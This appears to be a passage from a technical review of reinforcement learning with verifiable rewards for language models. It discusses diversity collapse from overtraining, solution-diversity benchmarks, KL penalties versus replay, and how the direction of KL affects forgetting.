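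Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs with eight attempts per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

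In another experiment, the model trained only on problems with no correct attempts in the current group. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the drop grew as the success rate rose. This experiment is stronger evidence than the timing alone because it changes which problems the model trains on.

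They argue in part that one success in eight attempts implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. That holds if the true success rate is near one in eight, but the model may have solved a much harder problem by luck. At a true success rate of 0.1%, pass@256 is only 23%.

If overtraining is the main cause, stopping earlier or skipping solved problems should preserve coverage without changing the divergence. DPH-RL offers some support for this, since removing mastered prompts from the reward loss helped on Spider even with a very weak penalty. A stronger penalty helped further, so overtraining doesn't explain the whole effect.

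### Measurements of solution collapse

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to measure the loss of solutions directly. Its five types of task include graph colouring and Python programming, and a program checks both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on each type of task. Correct solutions became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of Python test problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22.

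High accuracy can hide this concentration. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released in July 2026, solved all 128 harder graph-colouring problems in each of eight attempts, but those attempts produced an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem. Even with 512 attempts per problem, the model missed many known solutions. These results come from a finished commercial model, so they can't show which part of its training caused the concentration.

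The most relevant experiment for choosing a penalty varied the strength of a KL penalty toward the starting model. A stronger penalty preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8. The alternative was *replay*, which stores one correct example of each solution the model finds and trains on all of them equally. Averaged over three types of task, a KL penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity reduced accuracy. The penalty did better on Python and on choosing ingredients under constraints, where the starting model's outputs were already varied.

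Apart from an adjustment for length, replay minimizes forward KL to a uniform distribution over the stored examples. Its advantage therefore suggests that the choice of target matters, and isn't evidence against forward KL. A penalty toward the reference policy mainly preserves variety that the reference already has. Replay can also preserve a solution that was rare at the start, but only after the model has found it once. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that uniform replay preserved more diversity than a version that repeats solutions in proportion to how often the model finds them.

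### Forgetting and the direction of KL

In the forgetting experiments that Lambert describes, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (forward KL) with GRPO on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning caused larger losses on other tasks, even when it used the starting model's own correct answers. This contradicts the expectation that forward KL training should forget less if forward KL covers everything and reverse KL picks one peak.

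Simulations with bell curves suggest why. The target had an old peak for existing knowledge and a new one for the task. When the model had only one peak, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, forward KL had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and reverse KL had lost 0.70. When the model had two peaks, forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reverse KL moved the model's second peak and left the first largely intact. Language models have many skills, so the two-peak case is probably closer to practice.

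The reverse KL *penalty* doesn't seem to cause the reduction in forgetting. In most of the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, GRPO forgot about as little at β = 0 as at β = 0.05. They attribute the reduction to training on the model's own current answers. Generating new fine-tuning data at the start of each epoch also reduced forgetting substantially, without reinforcement learning.

*RL's Razor* (2025) links forgetting to how far the model moves from its starting point on the new task. Lambert reports a close fit (R² of 0.96) and gives the distance as KL(π_0‖π), which is forward KL when the starting model π_0 is the reference policy. So forward KL toward new data can increase forgetting while a forward KL penalty toward the old model limits it, and DPH-RL's results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues. Both groups trained on correct answers from the starting model, but Chen and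 colleagues used them in fine-tuning to teach the new task, whereas DPH-RL used them only to rehearse prompts the model had already mastered.
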